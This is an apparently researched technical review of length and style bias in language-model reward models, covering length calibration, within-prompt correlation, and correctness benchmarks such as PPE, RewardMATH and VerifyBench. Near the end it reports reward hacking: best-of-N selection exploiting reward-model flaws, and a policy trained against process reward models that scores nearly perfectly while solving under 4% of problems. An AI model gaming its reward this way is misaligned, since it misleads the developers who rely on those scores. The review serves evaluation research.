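1. Score a large set of responses and record the length of each in characters.
2. For each response, find the responses closest to it in length, usually a third of the dataset. Give each neighbour the weight $(1 - (d/d_{\max})^3)^3$, where $d$ is its distance in length and $d_{\max}$ is the distance of the furthest neighbour. A neighbour halfway to the edge gets a weight of 0.67.
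3. Fit a weighted straight line of reward on length through those neighbours, and read off its value at the response's own length.
4. Reduce the weight of responses far above or below the curve, then fit again. Three repetitions are the default.
5. Subtract the curve's value from each response's reward.

Suppose a 2,000-character answer scores 3.1 and a 500-character answer to the same prompt scores 2.6. If the curve is at 2.4 for the longer length and 1.5 for the shorter, the corrected scores are 0.7 and 1.1, so the shorter answer now ranks higher. The calculation took 30 seconds for 300,000 responses on a single processor.

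Huang and colleagues tried the method on 33 reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard. Their best-known result, an average gain of 3.11 points, came from subtracting a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character before applying the curve. The curve alone gained 2.93 points, though it lowered accuracy for five of the models, by about one point at worst. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023. Applying the procedure to Markdown features instead of length gained 1.86 points, and correcting both together gained 2.58, less than correcting length alone.

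RewardBench overstates the benefit of any correction of this kind. Huang and colleagues report that always choosing the shorter response is right 60% of the time on the benchmark, and 90% of the time in its harder chat section. The 1,135 pairs used to test GPT-6 are evenly balanced, but the whole set is not. A method that shifts scores towards short answers will therefore gain accuracy even if it overcorrects. When the researchers multiplied the subtracted curve by a constant, accuracy was highest at 1.4, which means subtracting 40% more than the bias they had estimated.

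They also used the corrected rewards for training. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B each wrote five responses per prompt, two reward models scored them, and the best and worst became a preference pair for DPO. Across the four combinations of language model and reward model, calibration raised the length-controlled win rate by about 7 to 10 points and shortened the average answer by 15% to 24%. But the length-controlled win rate is also designed to remove the effect of length, so it isn't an independent check. Results on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following are more persuasive. DPO with the original rewards lowered the average score, in one case from 63.7 to 55.3, and calibration reduced the losses.

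### Does length deserve no credit?

The calibration depends on a strong assumption. For two answers to a prompt, with lengths $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, it requires

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2) \mid \ell_1, \ell_2\big] = 0$$

Subtracting the estimated effect of length works only if a 500-word answer is, on average, exactly as good as a 50-word answer. AlpacaEval's regression requires a weaker condition, because its model term can account for a difference in quality between two chatbots. It requires that a chatbot's answers get no better compared with the baseline's as they get longer compared with the baseline's.

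The stronger assumption fails on RewardBench, where the better answer is more often the shorter one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail for particular sets of prompts, such as one where every user asks for brevity, and they offer the adjustable constant to handle this. But choosing the constant requires knowing how quality is related to length, which is the question at issue.

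*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) separates quality into two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in an answer, which the paper estimates with a measure of entropy, and it usually grows with length.

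One experiment separated length from information by repeating a GPT-4 answer so that it appeared three times. The tripled answer added no information, and it won fewer than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost badly. The GPT-4 judge was evidently not choosing on length alone, but these kinds of padding are crude, and a judge that rejects them might still reward subtler padding.

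They then asked GPT-4 for concise answers, for detailed answers, and for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical. Human judges and the GPT-4 judge compared these with GPT-4's standard answers.

| Win rate against standard answers | Human judges | GPT-4 judge, uncorrected | GPT-4 judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
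| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

In every row, the uncorrected rate is closer to the human one. Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable. That conclusion is premature, because the human judges may have a length bias too, so matching them doesn't prove that a rate measures quality. But the last row does give a reason not to take the corrected figure at face value. People preferred those answers two times in three, and the correction made them look no better than the standard ones. Either the human judges were mostly rewarding length or the regression removed a real improvement, and we can't tell which from the preferences alone.

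Dubois and colleagues found better agreement, but they ranked 38 chatbots, whereas Hu and colleagues changed the instructions to a single one. The results don't conflict, because asking one chatbot for more detail may well add useful information, even if differences in length between chatbots mostly reflect how their developers trained them.

An alternative is to compare answers of similar length from the start. Hu and colleagues wrote reference answers in five 200-word length bands and compared every test answer with a reference from its own band. GPT-4's win rates then came within 1.2 points of the human ones for all three kinds of answer. Matching lengths also reduced the measured gain from DPO, which longer answers had inflated. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model, DPO added 8.3 points to the win rate against the usual references and 7.0 against references of matching length.

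Hu and colleagues also found that, on average, all ten reward models scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. They present this as evidence of length bias, though they say the detailed answers also contained more information.

FiMi-RM, a debiasing method from Zhao and colleagues, builds on their non-linear curve of reward against length, which flattened at about 100 tokens. A small network learns to predict the reward from length alone. The reward model then continues training with an extra penalty on the correlation between its scores and those predictions, and training alternates between the two networks. For the reward model built on Gemma2-9B, accuracy fell from 81% to 69% on pairs where the preferred response was longer and rose from 48% to 66% on the rest. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

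A flexible curve describes the relationship better than a straight line, but it doesn't show how much of the relationship is bias. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that people often favour more detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so the right correlation between preference and length may not be zero. Their training penalty still pushes the reward towards zero correlation with the predictions made from length.

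### The 2026 re-test

The calibration has another problem, which would remain even if length deserved no credit. Huang and colleagues state their assumption about two answers to the same prompt, but they fit the curve to answers from all prompts together. If some prompts tend to produce both longer answers and higher scores, the curve will include that difference between prompts, which may be meaningless because raw scores may not be comparable across prompts.

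In May 2026, Lamparth and colleagues published a test of how much this matters in practice. They used four recent reward models (three from the Skywork V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI) and an older one built on DeBERTa. The prompts came from AlpacaEval and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. A small Llama model wrote 64 responses to each prompt. The researchers fitted the curve on some prompts with the original default settings and measured its effect on others.

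The calibration succeeded by the pooled measure, reducing the mean absolute correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. The within-prompt correlations were quite different.

| Within-prompt correlation, before and after calibration | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168, +0.048 | +0.297, +0.015 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061, −0.099 | +0.030, +0.146 |
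| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | +0.134, −0.065 | +0.022, +0.112 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | +0.065, −0.138 | −0.005, +0.134 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088, −0.228 | −0.024, +0.074 |

On AlpacaEval, all four recent models ended with a negative correlation, and three of them were further from zero than before. On GSM8K, all four ended with a positive correlation and were further from zero than before. Only the old DeBERTa model, which began with the strongest length preference, improved on both sets of prompts.

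Calibration had a mostly small effect on the selected answers. Lamparth and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of the 64 responses, before and after calibration. On AlpacaEval, the calibrated choices won between 48.2% and 51.2% of length-controlled comparisons with the original ones. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the Allen Institute model's choices fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while accuracy for the other four models changed by 0.6 points or less. The researchers note that the length-controlled win rate can itself shift when the length of the selected answers changes, so they don't rely on it alone.

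A different correction, which removes a length-related direction from the reward model's internal activations, brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five models on AlpacaEval. Fein and Lamparth had helped devise that method, so they had a stake in the comparison. The failure of the pooled measure doesn't depend on that comparison.

### How a correction can reverse the bias

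An example with invented numbers shows how the pooled correlation can vanish while the within-prompt correlations get worse. One prompt asks a factual question and the other asks for a travel plan. Each has three answers, and the reward model adds 0.1 to the score for every extra 100 words. The travel plans are longer and also happen to score 3.2 points higher on average.

| Prompt | Words | Original reward | Value of pooled line | Corrected reward |
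|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 100 | 1.0 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| Factual question | 200 | 1.1 | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Factual question | 300 | 1.2 | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Travel plan | 500 | 4.2 | 3.4 | +0.8 |
| Travel plan | 600 | 4.3 | 4.1 | +0.2 |
| Travel plan | 700 | 4.4 | 4.8 | −0.4 |

Across all six answers, the correlation between word count and original reward is 0.94. The best-fitting straight line rises by 0.7 per 100 words, seven times the real length bonus of 0.1, because it mostly reflects the difference between the two prompts. Subtracting this line brings the overall correlation to exactly zero, but within each prompt it turns the bonus into a penalty of 0.6 per 100 words.

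After the correction, best-of-N selection picks the shortest answer to each prompt instead of the longest. The length preference is also stronger. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the longest answer had a 55% chance of beating the shortest before the correction, and the shortest now has a 77% chance of beating the longest.

The general rule for a straight line is short. Let $w$ be the slope of reward on length within prompts, $b$ the slope across the prompts' averages, and $\lambda$ the share of the variation in length that lies between prompts. The pooled slope is $\lambda b + (1-\lambda)w$, so subtracting it leaves a within-prompt slope of

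$$w - \big[\lambda b + (1-\lambda) w\big] = \lambda\,(w - b)$$

In the example, $\lambda = 6/7$, $w = 0.1$ and $b = 0.8$ per 100 words, so the corrected slope is −0.6 per 100 words. The corrected slope is zero only if the two slopes are equal or if the average response length is the same for every prompt. When reward rises faster with length between prompts than within them, the correction creates a penalty for length.

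When reward rises more slowly between prompts than within them, or falls, the correction leaves a bonus for longer responses. If the travel plans had scored 2.4 points lower than the factual answers on average, the pooled line would have sloped down by 0.5 per 100 words. Subtracting it would have raised the bonus within each prompt from 0.1 to 0.6 per 100 words. A similar effect may explain the positive correlations on GSM8K, since harder problems probably get longer solutions that are more often wrong. Lamparth and colleagues do not report the slopes between prompts, so this is a guess.

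The remedy is to remove differences between prompts before estimating the effect of length. One way is to subtract each prompt's average length and average reward, and Lamparth and colleagues recommend a centred correction of this kind. Another is to fit differences in reward to differences in length, using pairs of answers to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues did this when they calibrated GPT-4, because it judged answers in pairs and gave no separate scores. In the example, either method recovers and removes the true bonus of 0.1 per 100 words.

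### Which correlation to report

The within-prompt correlation is the figure to report for best-of-N selection, reinforcement learning and the labelling of DPO pairs, because all three depend on how a response scores against other responses to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues advise against relying on pooled figures alone for such uses. The pooled correlation is relevant when a developer compares raw scores across prompts, for instance by filtering a dataset to keep every response that scores above a fixed threshold. A length preference can then fill the dataset with prompts that call for long answers.

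Reports also need to give the sign of the correlation and separate the results by type of prompt. An average of absolute values does not show whether a model rewards or penalizes length. In the re-test, that average rose only from 0.103 to 0.116 on AlpacaEval, although the correlation changed sign for three of the five models. Combining AlpacaEval with GSM8K would also have hidden the problem, because the negative correlations on one would have partly cancelled the positive correlations on the other.

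A within-prompt correlation of zero between length and reward does not prove that a reward model treats length properly, since longer answers to a prompt may deserve higher scores. Measuring how much higher requires correctness labels rather than more preference data.

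## Scoring reward models against answers that can be checked

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that tests reward models on both preference and correctness. The preference part contains 16,038 pairs of answers with human votes from Chatbot Arena. The correctness part contains 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, and an automatic check labels each response right or wrong.

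### How PPE builds and scores the test

The recipe for the checkable part has five steps.

1. Draw 500 prompts at random from each of five benchmarks, or all of them if there are fewer. MATH has competition mathematics, MBPP-Plus has short Python programming tasks, and MMLU-Pro and GPQA have multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science. IFEval has instructions that a program can check, some of which concern length or format, so style there is partly a matter of correctness.
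2. Have one language model answer each prompt 32 times. Four models did this separately: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.
3. Run the benchmark's own check on every response.
4. Discard prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses are right, which leaves those with 4 to 28 right answers out of 32. Frick and colleagues relaxed this rule for some benchmarks with few valid options.
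5. Keep 128 of the remaining prompts from each model, or about 512 per benchmark.

The second step does the most to keep style out of the labels. The same model wrote both the right and the wrong responses to a prompt, so a reward model can't separate them by favouring a better writer's prose. The errors also arose naturally. Some other benchmarks plant errors, which may look different from natural ones.

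Frick and colleagues score reward models on this material in three ways. For pairwise accuracy, they draw five pairs per prompt, each with a right response $y^+$ and a wrong response $y^-$. Over a set $P$ of pairs,

$$A = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in P} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x,y^+) > r(x,y^-)\big]$$

The second measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. Imagine accepting every response whose score exceeds some cutoff. The ROC curve plots the share of right responses accepted against the share of wrong responses accepted, for every possible cutoff. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen right response scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

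$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(\tilde r^{+} > \tilde r^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\tilde r^{+} = \tilde r^{-}), \qquad \tilde r = \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

Here $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores among responses to the same prompt, so rescaling puts scores from all prompts on one scale.

The third measure is a best-of-N curve. Let $g(y)$ be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let $S_N$ be a random set of $N$ responses to a prompt. The curve shows how often the reward model's favourite is right:

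$$B(N) = \mathbb{E}_{S_N}\Big[g\big(\arg\max_{y \in S_N} r(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

There is no need to simulate the random sets. If $g_j$ is the label of the response with the $j$-th highest score out of $n$, then that response wins whenever it is in the set and the other $N-1$ members all rank below it, so

$$B(N) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j \binom{n-j}{N-1}\Big/\binom{n}{N}$$

At $N=1$ this is the share of correct responses. A good reward model's curve climbs from there towards a ceiling, the probability that at least one of the $N$ responses is correct. If the curve turns down, the reward model is choosing worse answers as $N$ grows. A larger set is more likely to contain a response with whatever flaw the reward model overvalues.

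Frick and colleagues included a scorer that scores responses only by length, and its curve falls steeply. On GPT-4o mini's responses, averaged over the five benchmarks, the answers it selected were right 55.4% of the time at the best point on the curve and 42.5% at $N=32$. For Athene-RM-70B, the strongest reward model in the comparison, the figures were 67.8% and 62.9%. A small drop means little, because the best point on a noisy curve can never be lower than the last, but the length-only scorer's drop of about 13 points is large.

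### How the labels can be wrong

Different kinds of check make different mistakes. In mathematics, PPE extracts the final answer, converts it to symbolic form and uses a solver to test whether it equals the known answer, so $1\tfrac{3}{4}$ and $\tfrac{7}{4}$ count as the same. Such programs can fail on more complicated answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that rejected $-4in$ because the reference answer was $-4n\mathrm{i}$, with the letters in another order and the $\mathrm{i}$ upright.

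The best source for error rates is *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong response. At least two people judged every response. A popular rule-based checker, math-verify, matched their judgments on 83.6% of numerical answers and 72.0% of algebraic expressions, but on only 19.4% of multiple-choice answers and 8.6% of free-text ones. The last two figures are odd, since half the responses are wrong and a checker that rejected everything would be correct 50% of the time. Presumably the scoring counts any answer that math-verify could not read as a mistake, whether the response was right or wrong.

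Language models judge answers more accurately when they can see the reference answer. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels 93.2% of the time and Qwen3-32B 95.8%. Their mistakes are more common on answers that can be written in several ways. GPT-4o's agreement fell to 87.1% on answers with several values and to 78.1% on equations. When an answer has several values, judges often reject a correct list because it is in a different order from the reference.

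Yan and colleagues also assembled 1,000 responses on which five strong judges had split three to two. The best judge scored 72.6% on these, only 1.7 points more than it would have scored by rejecting every response, since 709 of the 1,000 are wrong.

Aggarwal and colleagues also sampled 200 answers on which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed. Human annotators gave a consistent verdict on 168, and o3 was right in 94% of those. Because the sample contains only disagreements, it doesn't give either verifier's overall error rate, but it does show that math-verify both accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones. The annotators judged 93 of the answers not equivalent to the reference, and o3 was wrong ten times in total, so math-verify must have accepted at least 83 wrong answers.

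For code, the label comes from running the program on unit tests. When the label is wrong, it is usually because the program has a bug that none of the tests triggers. Suppose a bug affects 5% of possible inputs. Three randomly chosen tests would all miss it 86% of the time, while 100 tests would all miss it 0.6% of the time. Real tests aren't random, but smaller test suites still let more bad programs through. PPE puts the original MBPP tests in the prompt as examples and uses the more extensive MBPP-Plus tests to grade the answers.

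A program seldom misreads the letter chosen in a multiple-choice question, which makes this the most reliable kind of check, but the labels may be the least reliable because a response can reach the right letter through bad reasoning. PPE's 10% floor is meant to remove such lucky guesses, but it can't do so on GPQA, where questions have four options and a model that only guesses is right about 25% of the time. When a model only guesses, its right responses are argued no better than its wrong ones, so even a perfect judge of reasoning would get only about half the pairs correct. The highest accuracy any scorer reached was 0.63 on GPQA, compared with 0.86 on MATH, and guessing may be part of the reason for the gap.

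Multiple-choice options can also reveal the answer. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed them from a set of mathematics and engineering questions, o3's score fell from 69.1% to 62.9% and Qwen3-235B's from 69.3% to 55.6%. Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop, since open questions are harder anyway, but in one example the researchers saw Qwen3-235B work backwards from the choices.

How much do such errors matter? If a fraction $e$ of pairs have their labels swapped at random, a reward model with true accuracy $a$ has a measured accuracy of

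$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = a - e(2a-1)$$

With $a = 0.80$ and $e = 0.05$, the result is 0.77. Random errors therefore pull every reward model's score towards 50% without changing the order of the models. Errors linked to style, including notation, are a bigger problem. For example, if a checker tends to miss right answers in long responses, a reward model that favours length will look worse than it is.

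### What a length-only scorer gets

The length-only scorer is the most useful entry in PPE's results for detecting length bias, because its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the correct answer is longer.

| Pairwise accuracy | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | MBPP-Plus | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
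| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Length only | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.52 |

On MATH, right and wrong answers are equally likely to be the longer one, but on MBPP-Plus the wrong answer is longer about 69% of the time. Part of the length of the MBPP-Plus answers comes from comments explaining each part of the code, which Frick and colleagues had asked for because some models' programs were otherwise almost identical.

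These shares determine how a length bias shows up in the accuracy figure. Let $p$ be the length-only scorer's accuracy, $A_L$ a reward model's accuracy when the right answer is longer, and $A_S$ its accuracy when the right answer is shorter. Ignoring pairs of equal length,

$$A = p\,A_L + (1-p)\,A_S$$

A reward model with a strong length bias might have $A_L = 0.80$ and $A_S = 0.30$. On MATH it would score $0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.55$, which looks like weakness at mathematics. The same model would score $0.31 \times 0.80 + 0.69 \times 0.30 = 0.455$ on MBPP-Plus, and only this below-chance score hints at the bias.

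A bias towards short answers produces the opposite result. A scorer that always picked the shorter program would get about 0.69 on MBPP-Plus. Of the fifteen other reward models and language-model judges that Frick and colleagues tested on these pairs, only OffsetBias-RM-8B scored higher. Claude 3.5, which scored 0.86 on MATH in its better configuration, got 0.54 on code. This does not necessarily mean that it could hardly distinguish a working program from a broken one, because a preference for fuller explanations would have the same effect.

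A poor score on code does not prove that a reward model prefers longer answers. InternLM2-7B-Reward and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward both scored below 0.50 on code, but PPE's human votes provide evidence against length bias in Nemotron. When voters had preferred the shorter answer, Nemotron agreed with them 62.7% of the time, more often than any other scorer. InternLM2-7B-Reward agreed with them 45.8% of the time.

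Correctness labels can show that a reward model is better than a length-only scorer when Arena votes do not. Always choosing the longer answer agrees with 59.8% of Arena votes, slightly more than OffsetBias-RM-8B does (59.1%), so a developer who looked only at votes would conclude that the reward model was no better than counting words. On the checkable pairs, however, OffsetBias-RM-8B averages 0.64 and the length-only scorer 0.46.

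### Splitting the pairs by length

The accuracies $A_L$ and $A_S$ are more informative than their average, and anyone with response lengths and correctness labels can calculate them. The following example uses made-up scores for two reward models on eight responses to one math problem.

| Length in words | Answer | Reward, model A | Reward, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | wrong | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 120 | right | 1.9 | 3.2 |
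| 180 | wrong | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 200 | right | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 280 | right | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 300 | wrong | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 360 | right | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 380 | wrong | 3.8 | 1.0 |

Pairing each of four right answers with each of four wrong ones gives 16 pairs. The right answer is longer in 8 pairs and shorter in 8, so a scorer that used only length would get 50%, as on MATH. Model A gives one point for every 100 words and 0.7 points for being right. Model B's mistakes have little to do with length.

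The split shows a difference between the two models that doesn't appear in their overall accuracy or best-of-N selection. Both models rank 11 of the 16 pairs correctly (69%), and both pick the correct 360-word answer from all eight responses.

| Pairs ranked correctly | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer longer | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Right answer shorter | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| All pairs | 11 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

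Model A's gap is 62.5 percentage points. In its three successes in the lower group, the wrong answer is at most 60 words longer. Beyond 70 words, the length bonus outweighs the credit for correctness. Model B's gap of 12.5 points comes from a single pair and would mean nothing in a real test. A large gap in the other direction would suggest overcorrection.

One prompt is far too few. A real test would average over hundreds of prompts and estimate uncertainty by resampling prompts rather than pairs, because the 16 pairs here share eight responses and are not independent.

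Annotators' preference for length can affect preference labels but not correctness labels. Even so, a reward model without a length bias could be less accurate on pairs where the right answer is the shorter one, because short answers may skip steps, which makes it harder to see that they are right. Running several reward models on the same pairs helps here, as it did with preference data. If one model has a 40-point gap in accuracy between pairs with longer and shorter right answers, and the others have none, the pairs are not the cause.

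PPE includes a split of this kind for human votes. Starling-RM-7B-Alpha and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward have similar overall agreement with the votes, at 58.9% and 59.3%. On votes that the shorter answer won, Starling's agreement falls to 38.6%, so it must have done much better than 59% on the rest. Nemotron's rises to 62.7%. We can't tell from votes whether Nemotron is fairer or just biased towards brevity. The same calculation on PPE's correctness pairs would be better evidence, and Frick and colleagues have released the data needed to do it.

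### When different writers produce the right and wrong answers

How well a correctness benchmark detects reliance on style depends on how its right and wrong answers are paired. If the right answers come from one writer and the wrong answers from another, a reward model can score well by recognising the writer, even if every label is accurate.

In each mathematics pair in RewardBench, a person wrote the right solution and GPT-4 wrote the wrong one. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) points out that people often skip steps, so the right solutions are consistently shorter. A reward model that penalises long solutions, or GPT-4's style, therefore gets these pairs right whether or not it can assess the mathematics, while one that favours length gets them wrong even if its mathematics is sound.

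Their alternative, RewardMATH, has 483 problems. Each has nine wrong solutions from various models and one right solution, which GPT-4 rewrote from a human's solution in the more explicit style that models use. A reward model gets credit for a problem only if it scores the right solution above all nine wrong ones, so scoring at random would get 10%.

According to *AceMath* (2024), a report on a family of mathematics models, accuracy on the RewardBench pairs exceeds 95%, while most reward models score around 30% or lower on RewardMATH. The gap is smaller than it appears because RewardMATH scoring is much harsher, requiring the right solution to beat all nine wrong ones. A reward model that won each comparison independently with probability 0.87 would do this only about 30% of the time. The nine comparisons share a right solution and tend to succeed or fail together, so the pairwise accuracy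 behind a score of 30% is probably lower than 0.87, but it could still be well above chance. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) avoids this problem by using one randomly chosen wrong solution for each problem, so random guessing would score 50%.

The change in rankings is better evidence that style distorted the older test, because harsher scoring alone would probably not reverse the order. A small reward model built on Pythia 1.4B was among the best on the RewardBench pairs, but on RewardMATH it scored below Beaver-7B, which had come last on RewardBench. InternLM2-7B-Reward came top on RewardMATH but scored 0.44 on PPE's code pairs, so success on a clean mathematics test is little evidence that a reward model can judge code.

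RewardMATH reduces but does not remove the difference between writers. GPT-4 wrote every right solution and many models wrote the wrong ones, so a reward model that favours GPT-4's style still has an advantage. A follow-up paper, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025), makes its first rule of test design to minimise every difference between the two responses except correctness. PPE comes closer to this by using one writer per prompt. *RM-Bench* (2024) also comes closer, because GPT-4o writes both responses and each then appears in three styles.

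*Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) describes a test on GSM8K that compared language models' solutions with the dataset's own reference solutions. The best reward model, a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron, scored a wrong solution above the reference in 3.1% of cases, while the original Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B did so in more than 12%. The Skywork model may have been worse at mathematics, or it may have scored the reference solutions low because of how they were written. The comparison doesn't show which.

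Even when the writers match, a reward model's score on these tests may also depend on its mathematical ability. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.83 across eight open models between how well a model solves MATH problems and how well it judges RewardMATH solutions. A low score can therefore mean that a reward model follows style or that it can't do the mathematics. Measuring accuracy separately for pairs where the correct answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter helps distinguish the two, since poor mathematics on its own should lower both accuracies.

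### Does PPE predict what training produces?

Frick and colleagues checked their benchmark by training policies with the reward models it ranks. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, most of them from Chatbot Arena, and scored all the responses with each of nine reward models. For each prompt, the response a reward model scored highest became the chosen response, and one at a randomly selected rank became the rejected response. DPO on these pairs produced nine policies that differed only in which reward model had labelled the data.

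The researchers then put the policies on Chatbot Arena anonymously, alongside a few unmodified models, and collected 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024. The Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, with a margin of error of about ±10 points. The starting model scored 1178, and only five of the nine policies scored higher. The best policy, trained on labels from Athene-RM-70B, would win about 55% of its comparisons with the starting model.

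Pairwise accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of these scores, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their evaluations. The correctness measures did somewhat less well, and MATH was the best single benchmark among them. The correlation with the Arena results, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.75 for accuracy on MATH and 0.66 for the average over all five benchmarks. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results.

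Nine reward models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The usual approximation transforms the coefficient to $z = \operatorname{artanh}(0.77) = 1.02$, which has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{9-3} = 0.41$. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and transforming back gives a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.95, so the true relationship could be weak or nearly perfect. For the five-benchmark average, the interval runs from about 0 to 0.92. The 0.77 is also the best result from a large number of combinations of measure and category, and the highest of many noisy correlations tends to be an overestimate. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance.

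Frick and colleagues also recalculated the Arena scores with style control for length and Markdown. Correlations with the scores fell slightly for human-vote accuracy and did not change for the correctness measures. The researchers suggest that correctness may be a more robust measure of quality apart from style.

That is a reasonable guess, but the check hardly tests it. Style control moved none of the nine scores by more than 7 points, which is less than the margin of error, and barely changed their order, so no measure's correlation could have changed much. A better test would have included a policy trained on a reward model with a known length bias. The length-only scorer was available, but Frick and colleagues did not select it for training.

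DPO is also a less demanding test than PPO. The reward model does not score the policy's new responses during DPO training, so the policy has less opportunity to exploit a bias. The researchers acknowledge this and note that measures such as the end of the best-of-N curve may matter more for methods with a higher risk of over-optimisation.

### Results for newer reward models

Reward models have improved since PPE appeared, but the gap between their scores on preference benchmarks and on checkable answers remains. Yan and colleagues ran several reward models on VerifyBench's pairs without showing them the reference answers. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 93.3% on RewardBench, ranked the right response higher in 63.5% of pairs. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-RM scores only 82.1% on RewardBench but reached 78.0% on VerifyBench, so specialised knowledge evidently helps. However,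 VerifyBench draws its responses from 22 models, so the two responses in a pair may come from different models, and style may again have caused some of the errors.

*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary reward models with its own verifier, using best-of-N selection with up to 128 candidate solutions per problem. The verifier is a 4-billion-parameter language model that checks each solution in several steps and can run Python code to do so.

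| Selected answer is right, N = 32 and N = 128 | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 45.6%, 46.6% | 77.9%, 73.4% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 54.4%, 53.8% | 87.5%, 87.6% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 54.6%, 55.4% | 91.2%, 91.5% |
| Code-running verifier, 4B | 73.8%, 79.0% | 93.0%, 93.3% |

On MATH500, a sample of 500 MATH problems, quadrupling the number of candidates barely changed the accuracy of the three ordinary reward models' choices. The verifier picked a right answer for 79.0% of the problems at $N=128$, so at least that share had a right answer among the candidates. If all the scorers chose from the same candidates, INF-ORM, which gets about 96% of RewardBench pairs right, chose a wrong answer over a right one on at least 23.6% of problems.

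GRM's results on GSM8K fall from 77.9% to 75.5% to 73.4% as the number of candidates grows. A falling best-of-N curve is expected when a reward model has a bias that selection can exploit. Length bias would be the obvious explanation, although Shinoda and colleagues found that a 2-billion-parameter GRM was almost equally accurate on RewardBench whether the better answer was longer or shorter. Either the length bias appears only on mathematics problems, or selection is exploiting some other flaw. Plotting the average length of the selected answers against $N$ would help to decide between these explanations, and would take almost no extra work once the candidates have scores.

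*Reward Under Attack* (ICML 2026) gives reason to doubt that process reward models, which grade each step of a solution, are safer than models that grade only the whole. Rewording a correct solution barely changed its grade, so by that measure style had little effect on the models. But they often missed reasoning that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, and they rewarded answers that merely sounded careful. A policy trained to raise these grades came close to a perfect score while getting less than 4% of the mathematics right.

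## Rewriting the same answer in different styles

Two answers written independently always differ in more than length. A more controlled test is to have a language model rewrite one answer in several styles, then compare the reward model's scores. If the content stays the same, any difference in score comes from the style.

### Nine comparisons per prompt

*RM-Bench*, from October 2024, is the main test of this kind. Its prompts cover chat, mathematics, code and safety, and each comes with a right and a wrong answer. For mathematics and code, GPT-4o answered each prompt several times, and the researchers used known answers and unit tests to pick one right and one wrong. For chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then, prompted with 23 examples of corrupted sentences, inserted a factual error into it. Human annotators checked both versions. The same model wrote both answers to each prompt,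 except in part of the safety set, where an uncensored Llama model wrote the bad answers to 284 harmful requests.

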